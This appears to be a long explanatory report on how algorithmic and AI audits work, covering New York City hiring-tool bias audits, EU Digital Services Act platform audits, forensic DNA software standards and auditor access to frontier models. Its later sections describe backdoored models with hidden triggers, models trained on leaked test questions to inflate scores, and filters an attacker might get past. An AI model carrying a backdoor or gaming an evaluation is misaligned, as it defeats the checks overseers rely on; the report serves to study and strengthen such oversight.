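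Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can miss a large disparity if the employer's real cut-off is higher. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 15 of whom are men. The official ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0, but the ratio of their interview rates is 0.33.

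Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, not even the four-fifths rule. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer can break Local Law 144 by failing to get or publish an audit, but not by using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.3. The law standardises how bias is measured and leaves job seekers, federal regulators and the courts to judge the results.

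The ratio also covers only one kind of fairness. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* includes an objection that the audit does not assess validity, meaning whether the scores measure what they are meant to measure. This gap is serious because a tool that picked applicants at random would get ratios close to 1 for every large group but would be useless for hiring.

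### How the choice of data changes the ratio

Employers that use the same tool may pool their data for one audit. Suppose the employer with the ratio of 0.625 shares a tool with a larger company, where 400 of 1,000 men and 390 of 1,000 women advanced. Together, 440 of 1,100 men (40%) and 415 of 1,100 women (37.7%) advanced, which gives a ratio of 0.94. The first employer may publish that figure as long as it contributed its own data, even if the two companies were hiring for different kinds of jobs. Pooling is useful because many employers have too few applicants for a reliable ratio, but it can also hide a low ratio at one employer.

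In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits under the law that they could find up to November 2024. They often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. Audits of the vendor HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share results from the same analyses.

An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's worked example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, a rate of 41.2%, compared with 52.2% for white men, the group with the highest rate. The women's impact ratio is 0.789, the only one in the example below 0.8. The auditor could omit it because these women make up well under 2% of the applicants. The ratio for Native Americans of both sexes combined is 0.85.

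The exemption has a good statistical reason. If the tool had selected one more of those 17 women, their ratio would have jumped to 0.90, so the figure is weak evidence about the tool. The auditor must still publish the group's size and selection rate, from which a determined reader can work out the ratio. Even so, the rule mostly leaves the same groups out of the published ratios each year, because Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and Native American applicants are few in most data sets.

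Missing information probably matters more. Auditors are not allowed to guess applicants' race or sex, so they leave out anyone who did not state it. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 83% lacked this information for some applicants. The researchers calculated how far the omissions could shift each ratio. To find the lowest possible value, they assumed that all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question and that the tool had rejected them all.

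The same method can be applied to the city's example, which has 250 applicants of unknown race or sex. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. If all 250 unknown applicants were Black and rejected, the selection rate would fall to 170 of 640 and the ratio to 0.51. That is very unlikely, and Gerchick and colleagues recognised that their assumption was extreme. Under that assumption, 70% of the ratios they examined could fall below 0.8. The figure dropped to 28% when they assumed the missing applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

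Auditors can use "test data" if they judge the real data too sparse. The department has set no requirements for such data, and about 16% of the audit reports relied on it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which meant they did not test the tool itself. No impact ratio should exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did, generally because auditors differed over which groups could serve as the comparison.

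### Employers decide whether the law applies

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with open jobs in New York.

These numbers do not prove widespread disobedience. An employer with no posted audit may use no such tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. It may also still be looking for an auditor, be hiding a bad result, or have sent its notices by email. The students may also have missed the page. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others should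 have.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the definition of a covered tool, which depends on how the employer uses the tool. An employer that gives equal weight to a tool's score and an interview can treat the tool as exempt, because the score does not outweigh every other criterion, but one that gives the score slightly more weight needs an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, which may count as a success for the law.

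The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, violate that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The low count may therefore reflect which audits were posted as well as how fair the tools are. At $1,500 a day, withholding an audit for a year costs at most about $547,500 for a single violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination suit.

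Results look worse in the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, where 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The difference is partly due to how the results are counted. An audit can report more than 20 ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across many audits. We can't tell from either study what the unpublished audits contain.

The city has done little to find out. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller judged the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Its staff found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems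 in the same audits.

The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work under its current commissioner, Sam Levine. Better reviews of posted audits will still miss employers that posted nothing. To reach them, the department would have to ask employers how they use their tools, or the city would have to change the law's definition of a covered tool. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Some employers would then have to audit tools that barely affect their decisions, but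 outsiders could tell who was breaking the law.

### Open-ended duties in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act sets few numerical thresholds. For example, platforms must handle complaints in a "timely" manner and suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Somebody has to decide what these words require before an auditor can test whether a platform complies.

In the first round of DSA audits, in 2024, the platform often decided what it was measured against. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* describes how EY, when auditing Facebook, copied the legal text into the space for audit criteria and added "management's definition" of unclear terms where one existed. Facebook defined "timely" as 72 hours and "frequently" as seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user's content in the country concerned for 24 hours.

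Holznagel objects that an auditor who adopts such definitions checks the company's compliance with its own reading of the law, when the Act requires an assessment of compliance with the law itself. For example, if Facebook wrongly removes a post about a demonstration planned for tomorrow and restores it 70 hours later, it has met its 72-hour limit, but the demonstration is already over. An auditor who accepts management's definition would only check whether Facebook met the limit, while a stricter one might decide that urgent complaints need a shorter limit.

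EY and Meta, Facebook's owner, had agreed in advance that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report makes Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. This is defensible because accountants have no authority to settle what a new statute means, courts will eventually do so, and one firm could otherwise condemn a platform for a practice that another firm approves. The Commission's detailed audit rules also partly support this position, because they require auditors to draw on information from the platform, including its benchmarks, when defining the criteria.

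Holznagel reads that provision as covering only compatible metrics, and regards disagreement between auditors as useful while the law is new. The stronger argument on this side is that auditors can't avoid interpreting the law by leaving it to the client, because accepting 72 hours as "timely" is already a view of what the law allows. An auditor could also stop short of a legal ruling, and instead say whether the company's definition is a plausible reading and report how the company would have done under a stricter one, such as 24 hours.

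An audit can miss a problem when its criteria leave a term undefined. The Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what a person wants to see. Campaign groups complained that the choice of this feed on Facebook and Instagram was not "sticky", meaning it did not last. EY did not mention this as a problem. Its criteria did not specify whether a user's choice had to persist, so an auditor who only confirmed that the option existed would have found nothing wrong.

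Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, compared how auditors handled the Act's rules on recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees. Platforms must explain these systems in plain language and make the options for changing them easy to reach. Three platforms defined the same legal phrases in quite different ways:

| Phrase in the Act | Pinterest | Snap | TikTok |
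|---|---|---|---|
| "Main parameters" | Those most significant in determining recommendations | Primary factors determining the output | Broad categories of signals |
| "Plain and intelligible language" | No acronyms or complex technical terms | Simple vocabulary that is easy to understand | Written for a general audience with varying technical skills |
| "Directly and easily accessible" | Shown first as a pop-up, then reachable in one click | Available to all users | Redacted |

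Pinterest's definition of easy access is specific enough that the company could fail to meet it, whereas Snap could meet its own definition with an option buried under several menus. A positive conclusion therefore means something different for each company, and the public cannot know what it means for TikTok. Letting platforms set their own definitions also discourages demanding ones, because a demanding definition is more likely than a vague one to lead to a negative audit conclusion.

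The auditors' tests varied as much as the definitions. The auditor of Google and YouTube compared recommendations before and after a user changed the settings. Facebook's auditor appears to have worked mainly from documentation and sample changes. Chapman wants regulators, platforms and civil society groups to agree on definitions of the most important terms, and to draw on existing research into how people read disclosures and use menus.

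Auditors can choose a benchmark without waiting for such an agreement. When FTI audited X, it applied readability tests to decide whether the terms of service were clear, and disclosed the benchmark. A readability score is a crude measure of clarity, since short sentences can still be misleading, but critics can see what FTI did and argue for a better test.

### When the company's own policy is the criterion

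Management's definitions fill gaps in a law, but sometimes a company's policy is nearly the whole criterion. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a way to declare that a post is commercial, which mainly concerns influencers paid to promote products. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compares eight platforms' audits on this duty. All eight passed, although seven had a switch that labels the post and X told users to type hashtags such as #ad.

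None of the reports stated how visible or accessible the function had to be. Snapchat defined an "unambiguous" label as one "leaving no room for multiple interpretations", which only restates the word. For Facebook and Instagram, EY reviewed Meta's own policy on when users should declare a post, but Annabell argues that this policy omits situations in which European consumer law requires disclosure. An audit against the policy would therefore miss an influencer who followed it but broke the law.

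FTI passed X on this duty but recommended that X add a proper label. Annabell reports that X declined, partly because the auditor's conclusion had been positive. X had a point, because a label is optional if hashtags meet the criterion. An auditor who thinks a label is necessary should make it part of the criterion, where it can affect the result.

The White House accord relies more on company policy, because its auditors will assess whether each developer's internal controls work. Such an audit can catch a developer that promised to test every model before release and skipped one. It cannot detect that a promise was too weak, and the developer may be able to rewrite the promise before the next audit. An auditor can reduce both problems by naming the version of the policy in force during the audit period, listing later changes, and giving a separate opinion on whether the policy addresses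 the main risks.

### A technical standard that left too much open

An independent technical standard may not solve this, even though the auditee does not write it alone. The most detailed evidence comes from forensic science. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines ASB 018, an American standard for testing probabilistic genotyping software. Crime laboratories use this software when a sample contains DNA from several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the DNA results are if a suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not.

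Each laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases. The researchers treat these tests as audits, although they are closer to first-party audits because the laboratory examines a system it plans to use itself. They obtained five reports on STRmix, a program that 91 American laboratories use, and compared them with every requirement in the standard. All five could be read as compliant, but they left large questions open:

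- **No pass mark.** The standard speaks of "predetermined specifications" but never requires a laboratory to write any down. Maryland's state police laboratory found false negative rates of up to 16% and false positive rates of up to 1.3%, and concluded that the software performed "as expected". It had not stated beforehand what it expected.
- **Narrow tests.** An analyst must estimate how many people's DNA is in a sample and enter the number. Two laboratories gave the software the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. In a New York City test that used analysts' estimates, they guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. All five reports tested accuracy only on samples from one person, the easiest kind.
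- **No limits on use.** The standard's purpose is to establish which kinds of samples the software can handle. None of the laboratories used the errors it found to rule out any kind of sample.

The wording of the standard made this possible. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, and they can do either in a few sentences of discussion. It requires "sufficient" studies without specifying how many samples are enough, so Maryland could use a single four-person sample to test whether repeated runs agree. It also lists accuracy and user input as separate requirements, so a laboratory can test each without measuring how the analyst's mistakes affect accuracy.

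These gaps can affect trials. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. A defendant cannot make that argument if the laboratory never set a range. In another case, *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted a program's compliance with the standard as a reason to admit its results.

The study has limitations. Jin and colleagues chose the most lenient reading wherever the standard was ambiguous, and a strict assessor might have failed some of the reports. Three of the five reports predate the standard, and only the Maryland report is presented as complying with it, so the study does not show that laboratories exploited the wording. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving this kind of evidence. But the central finding, that the standard lets a laboratory define success after seeing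 the results, is fairly easy to check against the standard's text.

The researchers recommend that standards state who must do what, the minimum amount of testing, and the intermediate steps. Here, the standard could require each laboratory to set a maximum false positive rate for every type of sample before testing, and to stop using the software on any type where the rate is higher. If Maryland had set a limit of 1%, its rate of 1.3% would have failed, and it would have had to stop using the software on that type of sample.

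### How much can be fixed now

Genotyping software does one job, and researchers can prepare test samples with known answers. Most questions about general-purpose AI are harder to answer. There is no agreed measure of how much a chatbot helps a would-be attacker, or of how much a recommender system harms civic debate. If a law set a numerical limit for either today, it would probably also require a poor test, and companies would tune their systems to pass it.

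New York's experience suggests that a formula alone does not determine how an audit is done. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor, or a standards body, decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The department defended its lack of requirements for test data by saying that this left room for best practices to develop. Some auditors used random numbers as test data.

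Lawmakers can set rules for choosing audit criteria before anyone agrees on the criteria themselves. They can require the auditor to publish, before testing, what it will measure, what result would count as a failure, and which version and uses of the system the conclusion will cover. The auditor would have to give a reason for changing the measure later. These rules would prevent the auditor from choosing criteria to fit the result and would let outsiders compare one company's definition of "timely" with another's, but they would not guarantee good criteria.

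Numbers that are likely to change belong in an agency's rules, which are usually easier to amend than a statute. New York's department published two drafts of its rules and revised them after public comments before adopting a final version in 2023. The comments improved some details, such as the duty to report how many applicants have no recorded race or sex. But the companies that the law would cover could also take part in the process, and research cited by Gerchick and colleagues found that industry lobbying shaped the definition that now lets many employers decide they are exempt.

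## The exchange of information before an audit

Before testing begins, the auditor has to learn how the system works and which records the auditee keeps, and the auditee has to learn what the auditor will accept as proof. As an outsider, the auditor doesn't know which documents exist or what the staff call them. Staff who have never been through an audit can easily send a long policy on complaints when the auditor needs evidence that somebody followed it on a particular day.

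Misunderstandings at this stage are often innocent and tend to persist. Suppose an auditor asks a platform for all complaints about its recommender system. The platform files these as "feed quality tickets", so the employee who handles the request searches for the wrong words, finds nothing and replies that there are none. The auditor then rates the recommender as low-risk and plans only limited testing. If someone discovers the mistake five months later, the old logs may be gone and the report may be due in two weeks.

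No experiment like the one in Gujarat seems to have compared ways of exchanging information before an audit, so the case for one way over another depends mostly on reasoning and a few documented audits.

### What a platform must send under Article 5

The most detailed legal rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits under the Digital Services Act. Article 5 requires the platform to send three sets of information at a time it agrees with the auditor, and in any case before the auditor carries out any procedure:

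- A description of the internal controls for each legal duty. An internal control is a measure the platform uses to make sure that it complies, such as a weekly check that moderators answered complaints on time. The platform must include all its present and historical measurements, the benchmarks by which it judges its own compliance, and supporting documents.
- Its own preliminary analysis of two risks, if it has made one. Inherent risk is the chance of breaking a duty because of what the service is and how people use it. Control risk is the chance that the platform's controls will fail to prevent or correct an error in what it gives the auditor.
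- An explanation of who decides what, what the compliance department does, which IT systems and data sources matter, and how the relevant algorithms work and affect each other.

The historical measurements are probably the most valuable item, because a platform that sent only the current month's figures could hide poor results from earlier months. The risk analysis is the weakest item, because a platform that never made one has nothing to send.

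The auditor can request everything else during the audit. The platform must then give access "without undue delay" to all data necessary for the audit, including personal data, and to its procedures, IT systems, test environments, staff and premises. It must also help the auditor get material that its contractors hold. The European Commission gives the example of training material for outside moderators. Article 5 sets no deadline in days for any of this.

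The auditor uses the first batch of information to plan its tests. The final report must describe the criteria, tests and evidence the auditor planned to use at the start, and any later changes.

Apple's *Independent Audit on the App Store* (2025), which covers the year to 31 May 2025, lists what EY gathered to plan the audit. Apple supplied internal audit reports, answers to written requests, and its risk assessment for each article of the law, with flowcharts. EY also read published audit reports on similar services. Before designing its tests, EY questioned staff or had them walk it through the relevant processes.

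For several duties, EY later asked management whether anything significant had changed since the walkthrough, and management answered that nothing had. If EY had misunderstood a process during the walkthrough, this question might not reveal the error, because managers would have no change to report.

### The engagement agreement

Article 5 does not require the auditor to explain in return what will count as proof. The engagement agreement gives the platform some of this information. Under Article 7, it must contain a complete list of the duties the auditor will examine, the platform's procedures and contact points for data requests, the start and end dates, the auditor's responsibilities and a procedure for resolving disputes. The auditor must annex the agreement to the report, together with any other contract or letter about the audit, so a side letter that narrows the scope should also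 be disclosed.

According to the European Commission, the platform should not give the auditor "any guidance" on methods or use contractual limits or incentives to influence the auditor's choices. But Article 7 leaves the dispute procedure to the two sides and doesn't require an outside arbitrator, so they could agree to have their senior managers meet and resolve disputes.

The public may be unable to read the agreement even when it is annexed to the report. EY and Apple signed theirs on 27 February 2025, and the annex takes up about eighteen pages of the report, but the public version has only a heading and the word "CONFIDENTIAL". This is legal because a platform may remove confidential information from the public version if it gives regulators the full text and its reasons for removing it.

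The Commission can therefore read the agreement, but researchers and users can't. Some details in such contracts, like fees and employees' contact information, may deserve protection. But the list of duties, the dates and the dispute procedure don't seem sensitive, and the Commission could require platforms to publish at least those.

The six signatories of the White House accord are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for their controls exist, so their first agreements can hardly list everything the auditor will check. The signatories will need a clause for adding the standards later and a public record of what they and their auditors added.

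### Four other designs

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) addresses the auditee's uncertainty about proof most directly. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues were affiliated with BABL AI, a firm that carries out such audits, and had used the framework for New York City's hiring audits. Under the framework, the auditor first uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system works and whether, for example, anyone has tested it for bias. The auditee then submits documents against a published list of criteria. The auditor forms a preliminary opinion, asks for any missing evidence, and finally checks that the evidence is true.

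For hiring tools, the criteria are fairly specific. The employer must define the tool, describe the data, justify what it counts as a positive outcome and show who is accountable for bias. The employer can therefore work out in advance what a complete file should contain.

In this version of the framework, the auditee runs the bias tests and chooses the documents, and the auditor checks them. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors may judge other people's tests more impartially than their own, but accept that direct testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping.

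*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) presents the Impact-AI method for auditing projects that claim to use AI for the public interest or sustainability. The auditors gather information from outside sources as well as from the project itself. They first hold a "pre-audit conversation" to learn roughly how the project works and to settle the steps of the audit and whom to interview. They then request detailed funding information, earlier audits, project reports, and technical documentation of the models and datasets. They also read news articles, research papers and social media, and interview independent experts in the project's field. After this research, they adapt their interview guides, which contain 218 questions, by dropping some questions and adding others.

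Other auditors should copy the expert briefings. An auditor who has discussed a wildlife-tracking project only with its owners may not know that the cameras miss nocturnal animals, while an outside ecologist probably would. In the App Store audit, EY entered "Not applicable" in the part of the report form for third parties consulted. Impact-AI has had little testing, though. Its developers had tried it on one project, at their own institute. It also works only with owners who agree to take part.

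Kalkar and colleagues focus more on what happens when the auditee disagrees. They want an independent verification organisation to write a pre-evaluation plan that states the question, the system version, its intended use, the people it may affect, the methods and the evidence needed. It also covers how the evaluator will get access and for how long. The evaluator records the plan before testing and must justify any later change, and the oversight body checks that the requests are proportionate. An auditee that objects to a request should propose an alternative. If the two sides still disagree, an independent arbitrator would make a binding decision.

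The final report would also separate the planned tests from those the evaluator thought of along the way, because making more comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. If an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An unplanned finding may well be right, but it needs a fresh test more than a planned one does.

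The arbitrator is still only a proposal, and the plan's main weakness is delay. A company could appeal every request while its model goes on sale, so the arbitrator would need a short deadline and the evaluator would have to continue with everything not in dispute.

Frontier developers describe an arrangement that leaves far more to their discretion. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier AI companies, sets out those members' practices in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The companies bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", give them only the minimum information necessary, and expect them to show beforehand that they can keep it secure.

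The information an assessor needs depends on the job. Someone repeating the developer's own tests may need the exact prompts and scoring rules. An assessor attacking the safeguards may get a list of known vulnerabilities to avoid spending time rediscovering them.

Article 5 requires a platform to supply all the data necessary for the audit, while in the Frontier Model Forum's account a frontier developer supplies the minimum necessary. The Forum's account excludes assessments of legal compliance, so it would be unfair to fault its members' practices for being looser than Article 5. Under both arrangements, auditors and companies will often disagree about what is necessary, and of these five designs only the pre-evaluation plan provides an arbitrator.

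### A worked example: auditing a hiring model

Suppose a retailer uses a vendor's model to score job applicants from 0 to 100. An auditor must calculate impact ratios, as auditors do in New York City, and judge whether the retailer manages the risk of bias. The requests below follow the criteria that Lam and colleagues developed for hiring tools, but the companies and numbers are invented.

| The auditor requests | The auditee sends | Refused or missing | Alternative offered | Entry in the audit record |
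|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates when each version of the model was in use | A log with one update, in March | Nothing | None needed | Separate results for each version |
| A year of scores, with applicants' stated sex and race | Records of 6,000 applicants | Sex or race of 1,500 applicants | None, since the auditor may not guess | Number missing; ratios cover 4,500 applicants |
| Definition of "selected", with reasons | A policy that counts any score above 60 | Any reason for choosing 60 | An interview with the head of recruitment | The definition, and the auditor's doubts about it |
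| Records of whom recruiters contacted | The last 90 days | Older records, which the retailer deleted | Interviews with recruiters | Contact rates cover 90 days only |
| The model's training data | A two-page description | The data, which the vendor calls a trade secret | Vendor staff run the auditor's queries while the auditor watches | No conclusion on whether the training data caused a disparity |
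| A risk assessment of the tool | One dated eight days after the request | Any earlier assessment | None | No assessment existed before the audit |

The request for contact records was not on the auditor's first list. During an interview, a recruiter mentioned that the software displays 20 candidates per page and that hardly anyone opens the second page. (Lam and colleagues discuss a similar case, and want whoever discovers such a thing to tell the colleague who checks the ratios.)

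By the retailer's definition, the tool selected 50% of men and 46% of women, for an impact ratio of 0.92. But recruiters contacted 12% of men and 8% of women, which gives a ratio of 0.67. If the auditor had relied on documents alone, the report would have given the ratio as 0.92, calculated correctly but from the wrong rate.

The vendor's refusal to share the training data doesn't prevent the auditor from calculating both ratios, but the auditor needs the data to find out why women score lower. In a supervised session, the auditor can get answers to specific questions, such as how many women are in the data, but won't find problems they didn't think to ask about.

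An auditee may also depend on a supplier that is slow to answer. Kalkar and colleagues recount that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its algorithmic system. The agency failed to give the state's auditors complete, credible and timely data, which impeded later audits. An auditee could reduce this risk by requiring the supplier to cooperate with auditors in the contract for the software.

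A good entry in the last column records what the auditor asked for and when, who refused and why, what they offered instead, and which conclusion the auditor could not reach as a result. "Access to certain vendor data was limited" would be true but too vague to be useful.

Some of the first audits under the Digital Services Act fell short of this. Holznagel quotes auditors who cited "potentially significant contrary evidence" as their reason for withholding conclusions on duties under investigation. In that explanation, the auditors did not identify anything they had requested from the platform and failed to get.

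Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information. That works only if readers count the result against the company. Otherwise, a company that expects to fail would much rather receive it than a negative finding. A regulator or customer could remove this incentive by treating an unjustified refusal to provide information as a failure to meet the criterion.

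### How much warning is too much

The retailer wrote its risk assessment because it learned from the auditor's request that it needed one. Applicants may benefit if the retailer takes the assessment seriously. But the record should include the assessment's date, because readers who learned only that an assessment existed would think the retailer had managed the risk all year.

The same conflict arises throughout the exchange. Talking to the auditee makes an audit more relevant, as the recruiter's remark did, and fairer, because nobody should fail for keeping good evidence in an unexpected format. But it also lets the auditee steer the auditor towards its best-run departments and prepare for the tests. Similarly, a list of known vulnerabilities can save an assessor time, but it may also draw attention away from areas that the developer never examined.

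Preparation is less of a threat when an audit covers conduct over a period. Apple and EY signed their agreement almost nine months into the audited year, so Apple could improve its conduct in the last three months but could not change the first nine without falsifying records. EY also gave a negative conclusion on one requirement even though Apple had fully corrected the problem before the year ended. A test of a frontier model, by contrast, usually measures the version that the developer supplies that week, and a developer that knows the questions can train the model on them.

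It is harder to stop the auditee from framing the audit, because auditors under the Digital Services Act have to draw on the platform's own benchmarks when they set their criteria. EY goes further in the App Store report, saying that its professional standards prohibit it from developing its own criteria. If EY finds a platform's benchmark inadequate, it can conclude that the platform did not meet the duty, or that EY lacks sufficient criteria to decide. FTI applied a readability test to X's terms of service, which suggests that not every auditor feels so constrained.

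EY reached a positive conclusion on 87 of the App Store's 90 requirements. Much of that result depended on benchmarks that Apple had written before the audit began, though they weren't necessarily lenient, since Apple may have complied. Before opening a platform's documents, an auditor can resist some of the platform's framing by listing the risks and records it expects to find. Comparing that list with the documents would take an afternoon, and the auditor could then ask about anything the platform left out.

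A sensible rule is to tell the auditee the criteria, the kinds of evidence that would meet them and the dates of the work, but not which cases the auditor will pick or what it will ask the model.

### Samples and test questions

Article 12 of the Regulation bars the platform from interfering in how the auditor chooses its samples. The auditor should get an index of all the cases, choose from it at random and request the chosen files on a short deadline. If 5% of a platform's complaint files are faulty, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but a platform that has three weeks to produce those files can repair the faulty ones before handing them over. The European Commission also mentions tests on live systems, including automated data collection and deliberate attacks, and the auditor can do some of these without warning.

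Secrecy matters even more for the questions used to test a model. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, Britain and the United States, warns about contamination. A model trained on a test's contents or format may score higher than it would on unseen questions. Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping the questions, the answers or both private.

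UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises its Canadian counterpart's argument that evaluators should clearly state their purpose and methods. On this view, they should withhold only details that could be misused or contaminate later tests, such as test data about biological weapons or successful attacks on a model.

A private test set may not stay private, because the evaluator often has to send the questions to a model on the developer's own servers, which may store them. The evaluator can still withhold the answers, or run the test in an environment that the developer can't observe. It can also write new questions each time, though this takes more work and makes it harder to compare versions of a model.

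Mixing old and new questions also helps auditors detect leaked questions. If a model gets 90% of last year's questions right but only 70% of new ones of the same difficulty, it has probably trained on the old ones. Auditors can check the retailer's hiring model the same way, using old and new batches of test résumés.

The engagement agreement can forbid the developer from keeping the test material after a certain date or using it for training. The evaluator has to ask for this clause, because the Delegated Regulation contains no such ban. Kalkar and colleagues propose limits on copying and keeping information, but their purpose is to protect the company's secrets from the evaluator. A ban on training is also hard to enforce, because outsiders rarely see what a model was trained on.

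Marker data can help detect whether test files have leaked into a model's training data. The evaluator puts a unique string, such as 20 random digits, into each test file. Later, the evaluator gives a new version of the model the first ten digits and asks for the rest. A model that had never seen the file would have a one in ten billion chance of guessing them, so a correct answer is almost conclusive evidence of a leak.

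A correct answer doesn't prove that the developer broke its promise, because the file may have leaked onto the internet and been collected by accident. A wrong answer proves even less, because the developer may have removed the string of digits before training, or the model may have learned from the questions without memorising the string. An invented fact, such as the melting point of a chemical that doesn't exist, is harder to filter out because it looks like any other test question.

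### Enough time to do the work

An auditee can also limit an audit by sending documents late. Kalkar and colleagues note reports that developers have demanded very short turnaround times from evaluators. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, worry that tight timelines and chains of subcontractors could weaken ambitious methods in audits of online platforms.

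The Delegated Regulation requires an audit to last long enough for the auditor to reach reasonable assurance, but it sets no minimum number of days. EY spent six months collecting evidence on the App Store, which would have allowed only about two days for each of the 90 requirements if EY had examined them one after another.

An engagement agreement could start the audit period only when the auditee has delivered everything due before testing, and extend the deadline by the length of any later delay. This would suit voluntary evaluations of frontier models if the developer also postpones the release. Platforms under the Digital Services Act need an audit every year, so their auditors have less room to extend the deadline. These auditors can at least record which documents came late and which tests they dropped as a result.

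## Access to systems, data and staff, and how auditors check what they are given

An auditor with plenty of time can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company shows only part of the system, or hands over records that somebody has tidied. Each kind of access supports some claims and leaves others open:

| Access | What an auditor can claim | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The system gave these outputs to these inputs | Whether other inputs produce worse outputs |
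| Model internals | An ability or weakness exists even if ordinary use hides it | Whether customers get the same version |
| Training and test data | The model learned from certain material, or a group is missing from it | How the finished model behaves |
| Logs | What the system did on particular dates | Anything the company did not record |
| Documents | The company had a policy or made a decision | Whether staff followed it |
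| Staff interviews | How employees describe their work | Whether the description is accurate |
| Premises | Which equipment and security measures are there on the day | What happens on other days or on rented servers |

Most conclusions need several kinds of access. Suppose a developer claims that a filter blocks all requests for help with making nerve agents. An auditor can send 200 test requests and confirm that the filter blocks them. The logs may show whether the filter was running for every customer last month. An engineer might then mention in an interview that one large customer has an exemption, and the auditor would ask for the document that approved it.

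### The 2024 argument against relying on queries

The current debate about access began with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Black-box access lets auditors only query a model, white-box access gives them full access to its internals, and grey-box access is anything in between. The paper added the term "outside-the-box" for access to material such as source code, training data and internal test results. At the time, voluntary outside audits of leading models relied mainly on queries. Google had argued to EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

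Casper and colleagues object that nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. This makes queries unreliable for finding rare failures such as backdoors, where a hidden trigger makes the model misbehave. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who can only query the system cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, which is a problem if an attacker might get past the filter.

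An auditor with access to a model's internals can search more systematically for inputs that make it misbehave. Gradients indicate how small changes to an input would affect the output, so software can follow them towards such an input. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. Even access to the model's output probabilities saves a lot of work. If a model gives a forbidden one-word answer 1% of the time, an auditor who can read the probabilities sees this straight away, whereas one who can only read the answers could ask 100 times and still have a 37% chance of never seeing the forbidden one (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

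The argument for access to a model's internals is strongest when an auditor wants to claim that something is absent. One successful query is enough to prove that a model can give dangerous instructions, and an auditor calculating a hiring tool's impact ratio has little use for its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Access to internals also doesn't guarantee that anyone can interpret them. But later research has supported the argument. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered dangerous abilities that queries had missed.

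### What evaluators of frontier models got in 2025 and 2026

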